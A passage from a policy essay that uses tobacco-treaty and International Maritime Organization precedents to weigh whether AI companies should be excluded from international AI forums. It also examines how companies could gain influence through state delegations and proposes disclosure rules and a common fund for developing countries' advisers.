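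China's tobacco monopoly does not fit this scheme. The State Tobacco Monopoly Administration regulates the trade and the China National Tobacco Corporation makes the cigarettes, but they are in effect one organisation with two names. *Do China's e-cigarette control policies work?* describes the administration as both regulator and industry stakeholder, and notes that its authority now extends to e-cigarettes. *Marketing behind charity* also describes the same state body as responsible for both making and controlling tobacco. A delegate from the monopoly is therefore both a government official, whom China has every right to send, and a representative of the industry that the treaty is meant to keep out.

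Reuters (2016) reported that four of China's 18 delegates to the tobacco treaty's 2014 conference in Moscow came from the state tobacco monopoly. Before the next conference, near New Delhi, the treaty's leadership proposed refusing credentials to delegates with industry ties and asking them to leave the premises, but the members could not agree. The WHO FCTC's *Maximizing transparency of delegations from Parties and observers* (2018) then offered a compromise in which delegates would declare whether they had worked for the industry in the past five years. The declaration would be voluntary for government delegates but mandatory for non-governmental organisations, which have no vote and could lose their observer status over a conflict of interest.

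Some governments saw even a declaration as an intrusion on their right to choose their delegates. Corporate Accountability (2021), a group that campaigns against the industry, replies that the treaty's members themselves made the decision on declarations unanimously.

An AI forum that copied the tobacco rule would remove every American and Chinese company and leave both governments in place. The exclusion would affect countries unequally. China could send official bodies such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology to speak for its industry, and the US government could still ask OpenAI or Google for advice before each meeting. A small country without an AI industry would lose its chance to question the developers in front of the other participants.

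Tobacco control also aims to reduce the industry's sales, so health officials have little need of its advice. Most AI forums aim to change how companies build and test their products, which requires knowing what is technically possible. The tobacco comparison therefore supports excluding companies from some decisions, as the EU has done with its standards, but is a poor reason to exclude them from the forums altogether.

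### When company staff join state delegations

Companies excluded from a forum often seek influence in other ways. Corporate Accountability reports that during the 2016 tobacco conference, Philip Morris International ran an operation from a hotel an hour away, where its staff secretly met government delegates. Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4* reports that representatives of Brazil's tobacco sector met the country's permanent representative in Geneva several times around the November 2025 conference there. One group said it would defend the sector "behind the scenes" if it had to. VERA Files' *Tobacco industry friendly officials dominate PH delegation to Geneva conference* describes officials within the Philippine delegation who were sympathetic to the industry.

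Only states vote at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates ships, but each state chooses its own delegates, and some choose people from shipping businesses. In 2017 the research group InfluenceMap found business representatives in 31 per cent of national delegations at a meeting of the IMO's environment committee.

International Registries, a private company in Virginia, runs the Marshall Islands' ship registry, one of the largest in the world. For years the company's staff also did much of the country's work at the IMO. In 2015 the foreign minister, Tony de Brum, went to London himself to ask for a target for shipping emissions, which the country had strong reasons to want because it is made up of low-lying atolls.

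An American company thus had a part in a Pacific state's seat, which carried a vote. The arrangement would not have appeared in a count of corporate seats, and neither a cap on American companies nor a separate chamber would have affected it. Daugirdas notes that private actors have also entered other international organisations as representatives of member states.

AI companies could easily do the same. Many governments have few officials who understand advanced models, and a company that had lost its seat to a cap could offer one of them an engineer for free. The engineer would join the country's delegation and might draft its proposals. If the body decided by consensus, the company would then share in the country's veto, though its own seat had carried no vote. A Chinese company could do this as readily as an American one, perhaps as part of a deal to build a data centre.

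A forum could guard against double representation by publishing a list of delegates and who pays them. It could go further and bar company employees from casting a state's vote or leading its delegation. Governments that resisted declarations about tobacco would probably resist these rules too, so a forum may get only voluntary disclosure from states at first.

It would also help if small countries did not need the engineer. The resolution that created the Global Dialogue encourages governments, companies and foundations to pay for developing countries' participation, provided they disclose their contributions. Camelli and de Mooij point out that it gave the Dialogue no new money from the UN's regular budget. A common fund could pay for technical advisers whom the countries chose themselves. Donors would have to give up any say over who received the money, or they would gain another way to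 influence the delegations.
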